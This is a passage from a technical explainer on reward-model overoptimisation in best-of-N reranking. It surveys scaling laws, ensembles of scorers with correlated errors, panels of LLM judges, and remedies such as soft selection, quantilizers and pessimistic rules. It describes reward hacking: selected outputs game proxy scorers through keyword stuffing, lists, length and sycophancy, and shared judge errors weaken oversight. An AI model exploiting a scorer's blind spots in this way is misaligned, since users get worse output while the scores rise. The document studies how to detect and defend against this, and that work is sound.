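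- **Generator size.** A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A better generator did not exploit the scorer any faster.

Reinforcement learning produced a different curve, d(α − β log d). It needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak and declined more slowly, so the same KL value does not mean the same pressure on the scorer in both methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it eventually reached a higher gold score.

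The experiment measures only how well one model imitates another. It treats the gold model's scores as true quality even when they are wrong, and the two models may share errors that human judges would catch. The real decline could therefore start earlier than it does in these curves.

### What the 2026 reanalysis changes

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

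√min(log M, K)

To derive this, they assume that the qualities of possible answers are independent normal draws and that a given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The scorer has learned nothing about answers outside these comparisons, so selection can't be expected to do better than the best of those 2pM. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), which gives the log M term. The K term appears because a small KL divergence limits how strongly any method can favour particular answers.

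The right amount of selection depends on the scorer's training data. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data cannot support further gain, and more selection risks overoptimisation. Since K for best-of-N is close to log N − 1, a scorer trained on more comparisons can support selection from more candidates. The law also implies steeply diminishing returns from adding comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

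To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, and the team's statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). For the larger proxies, √(log M) did better on the test when the training labels had no noise. The results therefore support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

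The trend held when noise changed about a third of the training labels. It also held even though the gold scores weren't really normally distributed. On the four prompts examined, low scores extended further from the average than high scores did.

The reanalysis keeps the earlier finding that quality rises and then falls. Its formula describes how high the peak can be but not how fast quality declines afterwards, so it supplements the curve from Gao and colleagues.

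### When more candidates must eventually hurt

Khalaf and colleagues identify when a decline is certain. If all the outputs a generator could produce for a prompt are ranked by score, each has a position u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The position of the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1) and mean N/(N + 1), which is about 0.94 for 16 candidates and 0.985 for 64.

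Let r(u) be the true quality at position u. When N is large, only the top of the scale matters, and the winner's average quality is approximately

r(1) − r′(1)/(N + 1)

where r′(1) is the slope of true quality at the very top. If the slope is negative, the average starts above r(1) and sinks towards it as N grows, so more candidates must eventually hurt. If the slope is positive, more candidates must eventually help. The scorer's accuracy lower down makes no difference to this outcome.

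Selection may have to be very strong before true quality declines. If the decline occurs only among the top-scoring 0.01% of outputs, the best of 16 falls in that region 0.16% of the time and the best of 1,000 about 10% of the time, so few users would ever notice the problem.

In the example with the misleading phrase, quality rose, fell and rose again, so the paper's claim that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true quality is too broad. The claim holds if true quality rises and then falls only once along the score scale. Otherwise, a designer who finds one peak can't assume it is the highest.

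In an experiment similar to that of Gao and colleagues, the team trained proxies with 44 million parameters and used them to choose among up to 12,600 candidates for each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality, as measured by the gold model, rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. In others it fell from the start, so taking a single answer without any selection gave the best result.

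### How the scorer's error grows with N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the same trade-off without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and let C measure how rare good answers are. If an ideal system simply discarded the bad answers, and 5% of the generator's answers were good, C would be 1/0.05 = 20. (The paper calls C a coverage coefficient, but it is not the same as pass@N.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from the ideal system is at most

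C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because selection can favour outputs the scorer gets wrong. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected outputs can be up to N times as large as on ordinary ones. Taking the square root gives a bound of ε√N.

The best number of candidates, N, is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). Halving the scorer's error, ε, therefore raises the best N by about 60%. If the generator produces good answers twice as often, the best N falls by about 37%.

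The paper proves that for some combinations of generator and scorer the loss grows in proportion to ε√N, so no better guarantee is possible for best-of-N in general. Even with the ideal N, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas under a more cautious selection rule in the same paper it shrinks in proportion to ε. These are worst cases, in which the scorer's errors fall on exactly the outputs that best-of-N tends to select. Best-of-N has a much stronger guarantee when no good answer is too rare under the generator, and the team suggests this is why it did well on problems with a single correct answer.

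The team's results depended heavily on the scorer. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used each of four reward models to select one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with generating a single answer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
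|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

On GSM8K, using the smallest scorer to choose among more than 8,000 attempts gave a worse result than making one attempt, while the largest scorer improved accuracy substantially with the same generator. But the largest scorer was not always the best. The MMLU and MATH figures have margins of error of about 4 to 6 points, so only the larger differences on those benchmarks are reliable.

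*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that best-of-N looks better if the goal is to win comparisons against another system's answers rather than to maximise average quality. Its guarantee still includes a term for overoptimisation, because a larger N makes the winner more likely to be an output whose score misrepresents its true quality.

### Properties that no scorer measures

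Selected stories can get worse even when every scorer in a specialised ensemble is accurate, because some qualities have no scorer. The lighthouse system has scorers for relevance, event order and character, but none for humour, prose style or originality. Selection affects these unscored qualities only through their relationship to the scores.

Suppose originality and the combined score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The winner's average originality, in standard deviations from the generator's average, is then ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If ρ is zero, selection leaves originality unchanged on average. If ρ is −0.3, perhaps because the relevance scorer rates unusual stories too low, average originality falls by 0.53 standard deviations with 16 candidates and 0.70 with 64. This loss is not visible in the scores, which all rise.

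The plot-rescoring system described earlier, for example, had no scorer for a plot's length or the size of its cast, and both shrank.

A correlation measured over all candidates can also miss the problem, because selection draws mostly on the top scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how selection can make a model more likely to tell users what they want to hear. It shows that best-of-N weights each output by u^(N−1), where u is the output's score percentile written as a fraction. For N = 16, this weight is 0.86 at the 99th percentile, 0.46 at the 95th and almost zero at the 50th. Selection therefore increases any unwanted behaviour that is more common among the highest-scoring outputs than among all outputs.

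Suppose 10% of a generator's stories end with a heavy-handed moral, but 30% of those in the top 5% by score do, perhaps because a moral restates the prompt's theme. If the proportion is constant within the top 5% and within the rest, selection has this effect:

| Candidates | Selected stories that end with a moral |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 16 | 21% |
| 64 | 29% |

Gao and colleagues treat a missing property as another way a scorer can fail outside its familiar range. They cite a 2020 analysis by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which found that under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that omits some relevant features leads to unlimited loss, whatever the method. Best-of-N with a modest N stays far from that extreme because it can only choose among stories the generator already writes. If 2% of those stories are humourless and confusing but score well on all three properties, at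 most 32% of the winners from batches of 16 can be like that.

Adding a scorer for each neglected property reduces the gains on the properties already scored. Suppose m properties vary independently, each has a perfect scorer, and the system adds the scores with equal weights. The winner's improvement on each property is then the single-property improvement divided by √m. With 16 candidates, one property alone would improve by 1.77 standard deviations, three by 1.02 each, and nine by 0.59 each. Protecting many properties therefore means accepting smaller gains on each or generating many more candidates, and selecting from more candidates more strongly favours those that imperfect scorers overrate.

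## How far several scorers protect where one would fail

Having several scorers judge the same property can protect against overrated candidates if the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose five scorers each give one story a 2. Four give a second story a 1, but the fifth overrates it and gives it a 5. The fifth scorer alone would choose the second story, but its average across all five is only 1.8, so the first story wins. Averaging would fail if the fifth scorer gave the second story an 8, because its average would rise to 2.4. If all five scorers overrated the second story, no way of combining their scores would help.

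### How many scorers an ensemble is really worth

The protection depends on how strongly the scorers' errors are correlated. If J scorers have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ, then

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The average of J scorers whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is as accurate as the average of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. With five scorers and a correlation of 0.5, this effective number is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more scorers cannot raise it above 1/ρ.

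| Scorers | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and error, using a perfect scorer to select from 16 candidates would give a winner with a quality of 1.77.

| Scorers | Winner's true quality | Amount by which the score overstates it |
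|---|---|---|
| One | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Five, independent | 1.61 | 0.32 |

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles. They trained five scorers on labels from a much larger gold model, which had 7 billion parameters. All five started from the same pretrained language model and used the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version the team flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

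They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance. The next table applies these rules to the two stories above, with the fifth scorer giving the second story an 8. The penalty is half the variance, which worked best for best-of-N.

| Rule | First story (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | Second story (1, 1, 1, 1, 8) |
|---|---|---|
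| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | −1.5 |

The team drew up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. With 44-million-parameter scorers, ensembles ended about 30% above the average single scorer when the labels were clean and up to about 75% above it when they were noisy. True quality never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it declined under the mean when the labels were noisy. Four scorers did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. Ensembles also helped when the scorers were larger or had more training data.

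Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that scorers built on the same pretrained model would share too many errors, so they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 scorers per task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without adding unsupported claims.

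On ordinary test data, the 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate, but they often chose different candidates as the best. When two of the largest scorers each chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not. The scorers also overrated their own choices. Choosing from 64 candidates improved the summaries by 2.2 points on the choosing scorer's own ratings, but scorers that shared its pretrained model measured 89% of that gain, and scorers with a different pretrained model measured 76%.

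The team therefore compared ensembles of five separately pretrained scorers with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often the selected output beat an unselected one, according to a larger reward model. All scorers have 3 billion parameters, the largest size, and each ensemble uses the mean of its scorers' scores.

| Scorer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
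|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average single scorer | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the scorers, so it could make the same mistakes. A second evaluator, PaLM 2, was not trained on that data. Its judgments also favoured both kinds of ensemble over single scorers. On Reddit summaries, they favoured ensembles of separately pretrained scorers over ensembles of separately fine-tuned ones, but on assistant answers they showed no significant difference between the two.

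Ensembles did not prevent faults that every member rewarded. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained scorers, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Training against individual members generally produced the same changes.

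Eisenstein and colleagues measured these faults after reinforcement learning, not reranking. Reinforcement learning moved the outputs much further from the generator's own than best-of-64 reranking does, so reranking would probably cause milder faults. It would still tend to choose longer summaries if every scorer favoured length.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
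|---|---|---|
| Source of training labels | A reward model | Human annotators |
| Difference between ensemble members | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed |
| Most candidates per prompt | 12,500 | 64 |
| Standard of quality | The model that made the labels | A larger reward model, PaLM 2 and measurements of the texts |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each study measured quality. The first experiment counted an output as better whenever the labelling model preferred it. If that model and the five scorers all had an unjustified preference for lists, the experiment would have recorded more lists as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues measured features of the texts directly, which exposed preferences that the scorers shared.

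For reranking alone, the two teams' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both found that ensembles chose better outputs than single scorers. The clearest declines that Eisenstein and colleagues report came from reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles were not enough. The ensembles also needed a small penalty on KL divergence, whereas a single scorer needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced quality.

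The teams also favoured different rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse. Cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller scorers on Reddit summaries. That exception fits the other team's results, because small scorers trained on noisy labels make more individual errors, which cautious rules guard against.

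The minimum is also unreliable when reward models have the arbitrary offsets described earlier. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this with a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

Later work has tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from one scorer. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains a reward model with eight internal components, then averages their parameters so that scoring needs only one ordinary model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better merged models generally reached higher true quality than ensembles of four scorers, although quality still declined after its peak.

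### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

A designer can use disagreement among the scorers to spot overrated candidates only when the scorers don't all make the same error. Suppose five scorers all give a story 8 out of 10. The designer can't tell from these scores whether the story deserves an 8, or whether it deserves a 5 and all five scorers added 3 points for its fluent prose.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation using only the scores can separate quality from an error that all the scorers share. If scorer j's score is q + eⱼ, where q is true quality and eⱼ is the scorer's error, then adding any amount h to q and subtracting h from every error leaves all the scores unchanged.

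If each error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent individual part uⱼ, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance among the J scores for one candidate. Error shared by all the scorers increases the error variance of their average but not their disagreement. With five scorers, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, the average has an error variance of 1.02 and disagreement is only 0.08. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.8, but the average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.2.

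If every scorer gives higher scores to lists, penalising disagreement between scorers cannot remove that bias. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human judgements, or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

Researchers often use a stronger judge's score in place of true quality, and subtract it from each scorer's score to estimate that scorer's error. Any random mistake by the judge then appears in every estimate and looks exactly like an error the scorers share. This makes an ensemble seem less diverse than it is.

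### What five reward models added

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much an ensemble's score can overstate the winner when K candidates compete. If v is the variance of the average's error, and the errors have thin tails like those of a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v log K)

plus any constant offset for the prompt, which does not affect the choice. The loss in quality compared with the best candidate in the batch is at most twice this amount.

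The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by only 41%. Reducing v allows a larger batch at the same bound, and how much larger depends heavily on the correlation between scorers. If one scorer chooses among 16 candidates, five scorers with a correlation of 0.5 could choose among about 100 without raising the bound, and five independent scorers could choose among about a million. These figures are limits on the worst case and do not hold for the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

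Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on real data by forming all 31 possible panels from five reward models. The panels chose among up to 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem, written by a model with 360 million parameters. With 32 candidates, choosing by the full panel's average score gave a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single scorers did on average, though the uncertainty was large (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The full panel's scores also overstated the quality of the chosen solution less than single scorers' did.

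They then compared the plain average with five other rules.

| Rule for choosing among 32 candidates | Correct choices on 120 problems |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| *CARE*, which models hidden influences on the scores | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Average minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on error correlations | 13 |

None of the differences from the plain average was statistically reliable. However, only about 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, and it produced no correct candidate on 76 of the 120 problems. The rule could matter only on the other 44, which are too few to detect anything but a large difference. The result is also compatible with the gains from learned weights described earlier, which came from larger and more uneven sets of scorers.

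In a separate test, four reward models from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 models with independent errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between their errors. Afrin and Shihab measured these errors against another reward model, so that model's own mistakes may have made the four look more alike than they were.

### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

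People often combine models from several companies in the hope that their errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

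Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. This suggests that, in reranking, a scorer similar to the generator may approve the generator's typical mistakes.

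Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gave the panel an effective size of 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

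The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets and a test of preferences between chatbot answers, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although finding the best judge requires labelled examples.

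Using judges from different model families helped little. The correlation between two judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, apart from one unstable method that closed more of it on one dataset but did worse than plain voting on another.

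Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge could be marked wrong for choosing a reasonable minority answer, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences.

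| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would reach about 98% by majority vote, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached only 93.3%. Adding the five small models to the six stronger ones doubled the effective number of independent judges and improved the vote slightly, because the small models made different mistakes. The three best judges still did better without the small models. A designer should therefore consider accuracy as well as the effective number, because independent judges can still be inaccurate as a panel.

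The effective number can also miss a problem in part of a panel, because the average correlation over all pairs of judges can be low even when a few judges fail together often enough to decide the vote. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers so that a group of judges with a shared bias was wrong more often. The average correlation among all ten judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but 21% of the decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were now wrong.

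### Redundancy within each property

A specialised ensemble may contain many scorers and still have an effective number of 1 for each property. In the first lighthouse table, the character scorer gave continuation D 0.1 for bringing back the dead brother. If that scorer had missed the contradiction and given D 0.9, D would have averaged 0.87 and beaten continuation A's 0.80.

Suppose the designer adds two more character scorers, which give D scores of 0.1 and 0.2. D's average character score becomes 0.4, its combined score falls to 0.70, and A wins again. If all three character scorers miss the contradiction, D still wins.

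The formula also implies that computation is better used on a second scorer that makes different mistakes than on several similar ones. Two scorers with a correlation of 0.2 have the same effective number, 1.67, as five scorers with a correlation of 0.5. For three properties, that means running 6 scorers instead of 15.

The most promising scorers to combine are those that use different evidence, like the pair described earlier, where one judged patches by running tests and the other by reading code. For the rule about what characters know, a designer could pair a classifier trained on swapped names with a language model that must quote where each character learned each fact. The designer would then use labelled stories to measure how often both scorers misjudge the same story.

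Scorers that use different methods can still make the same errors, especially if they follow the same written rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models from two vendors, all judging text against the same criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the criteria as possible causes. For example, if the rule for the lighthouse story doesn't specify whether a character may learn something between scenes, every scorer that follows it could make the same mistake about the ferryman.

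## Limiting how hard the scorers are optimised

Adding scorers can't remove an error they all share, but a system can limit how strongly it selects on their scores. The simplest way is to draw fewer candidates, and the most demanding is to withhold an answer and ask a person.

An invented example helps to compare the remedies. Suppose 99% of a generator's continuations of the lighthouse prompt are ordinary stories. Their quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and their combined score equals their quality. The other 1% are "keyword stories", which repeat "lighthouse", "letter" and "brother" in nearly every sentence. Their quality is 0, but their combined score is 11.

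### Capping the number of candidates

The first remedy is to raise N only until an independent measure of quality stops improving. In the invented case, the probability that a batch contains no keyword story is 0.99^N, and the best of N ordinary stories has an average quality of 10N/(N + 1). The winner's average quality is the product of these two values.

| Candidates | Winner's average quality |
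|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 0.8 |

A cap of ten candidates is best here. It needs no new software and saves computation, but at the 5% success rate used earlier, it reduces coverage from 96% with 64 candidates to 40%.

To find the peak, a designer needs a quality measure that doesn't share the scorers' mistakes, such as human ratings. One set of rated outputs works for every N, because best-of-N weights each output by a known function of its score percentile. However, large batches draw their winners from a very narrow range of scores. Half the winners from batches of 256 come from the top 0.27% of scores, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs would include only about three from that range. The designer should therefore rate extra outputs from the top of the score range.

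Setting a single cap also means assuming that quality peaks at a similar N for every prompt. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt. In robotics, for example, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control model that proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a program scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then deliberately added errors to the simulator.

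With these errors, the share of runs completed safely across 60 tasks rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. But on one task, handing over a soda, it fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. A designer looking only at the average would have missed this. The size of the fall is uncertain, because each setting had only ten runs per task and the team singled out tasks that showed the problem clearly.

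### Softening the choice

Best-of-N always takes the top score, even when the runner-up is almost level. Soft best-of-N instead draws one candidate at random, with higher scores more likely to win. If candidate i has score sᵢ, its chance of selection is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. When T is very large, every candidate has nearly the same chance.

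Suppose a batch contains a keyword story that scores 11 and ordinary stories that score 9, 7 and 4. At T = 2, their chances of being selected are 65%, 24%, 9% and 2%. In the last column of the next table, an ordinary story that scores 2 replaces the keyword story.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the keyword story | Average quality | Average quality without a keyword story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top score | 100% | 0 | 9.0 |
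| T = 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| T = 5 | 42% | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Choose at random | 25% | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Softening helps only when the top score is wrong, and otherwise lowers quality. In this example, a temperature of 2 raises average quality only if more than about 24% of batches contain a keyword story. Only 4% of batches of four do, so softening would lower average quality at that size. It is more useful for large batches, which are more likely to contain an overrated candidate.

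*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the rule and proved that its results approach the tilted distribution as the batch size N grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/N. The tilted distribution multiplies the generator's probability for each possible output by exp(score/T), and it gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that ordinary best-of-N does not necessarily come close to this distribution with a finite batch.

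The method of Khalaf and colleagues for choosing the temperature, HedgeTune, has three steps:

1. Collect outputs that have both a score and a trusted measure of true quality.
2. Convert each score to a percentile.
3. Find the temperature at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs that the rule selects.

If the correlation is positive, higher scores still indicate better outputs, so a lower temperature would help. If it is negative, selection is already too strong. Converting scores to percentiles also limits the effect of extreme scores. In the example, a keyword story with a score of 15 instead of 11 would win 93% of the time at T = 2, but its percentile would barely change.

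Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after altering the scores to misrank the best-scoring responses. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a tuned temperature gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N for batches of about 50 or more. With trained scorers, the tuned rule reached the peak of true quality without the later decline.

Softening also helped the robots a little. The next table shows the results with 75 candidates and the best temperature for each kind of simulator error. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%.

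| Simulator error | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft choice | Violations, top score | Violations, soft choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Object positions are noisy | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 runs, so chance could explain part of these differences. The best temperature also depended on the kind of error, which a designer usually wouldn't know in advance.

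### Choosing at random from the top fraction

A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Taylor intended it for powerful AI agents. An agent that only tries to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't include avoiding one. A quantilizer would instead choose among the better actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take.

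For reranking, the trusted source is the generator. Let γ(y) be its probability of writing output y, and let c(y) be the harm that y does, which is never negative. Picking at random from the top fraction q makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(y) c(y)

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of an unselected output. This bound holds even if nobody can measure or identify the harm.

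Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit on harm, but MIRI reports that quantilizers are optimal among rules with the same limit. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a random choice from the top tenth is on average 1.75 above it. Quantilizing does need a larger batch. For example, picking at random from the top four of 40 candidates keeps the tenfold limit but requires generating four times as many candidates.

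The limit is useful only for rare faults. If 10% of the generator's stories have a fault, a tenfold increase could put it in every selected story. The limit also weakens when a system selects repeatedly, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system picks each of a story's 12 passages from the top tenth of candidates, a particular sequence of passages could become up to 10^12 times as likely as it would be without selection.

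Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another condition. Write true quality as the score plus a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k over the generator's ordinary outputs, then

average quality ≥ average score − k/q

In the invented case, the hidden part is −11 for keyword stories and zero for the rest, so k is 0.11. The top tenth has an average score of 9.7, so its average quality is at least 9.7 − 1.1 = 8.6.

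The guarantee no longer holds if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. A few brilliant but low-scoring stories could then offset some terrible high-scoring ones in the generator's average. A quantilizer would discard the brilliant stories and keep the terrible ones, so only unselected output would have a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game by training programs to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts. These programs did better on all three tasks than programs trained to maximise a misleading score. But compared with programs that imitated all the human attempts, they did clearly better on one task and somewhat worse on the other two. The programs learned to act rather than to choose among finished outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about reranking.

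### Regularised selection

Huang and colleagues designed their more cautious selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, so that drawing more candidates cannot push quality below a guaranteed floor. It gives each candidate the weight

w = max(0, (s − c)/β)

where s is the score and β sets the amount of caution. The program chooses the cut-off c so that the weights in the batch average 1. It then considers candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

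For the batch with scores of 11, 9, 7 and 4, setting β = 2 gives a cut-off of 6.33 and weights of 2.33, 1.33, 0.33 and 0, so the relative chances of selection are 58%, 33%, 8% and zero. Soft best-of-N gives similar chances at T = 2, but its weights grow exponentially with the score, while the weights here grow linearly.

This difference affects how many candidates are needed. If the highest possible score is R, regularised selection needs a number roughly proportional to R/β, while reproducing the tilted distribution by accepting and rejecting candidates can need about exp(R/β). When R/β is 10, these figures are 10 and about 22,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

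The guarantee assumes that the scorer's mean squared error is small on the generator's ordinary outputs. The best β depends on that error and on how rare good answers are. Both are usually unknown, so a designer needs quality ratings to tune β.

In the Phi-3-Mini experiment described earlier, the cautious rule mainly helped with weaker scorers. With the smallest scorer on GSM8K, it raised accuracy by 0.9%, whereas best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With the 2-billion-parameter scorer on MMLU, it raised accuracy by 14.3%, compared with 7.6% for best-of-N, though the margins of error overlap. With the 3-billion-parameter scorer, the two rules performed nearly equally on every test. The comparison also favoured the cautious rule, because the team tuned β but not N for best-of-N. Simply capping N might have achieved some of the same gain.

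### Marking down unfamiliar candidates

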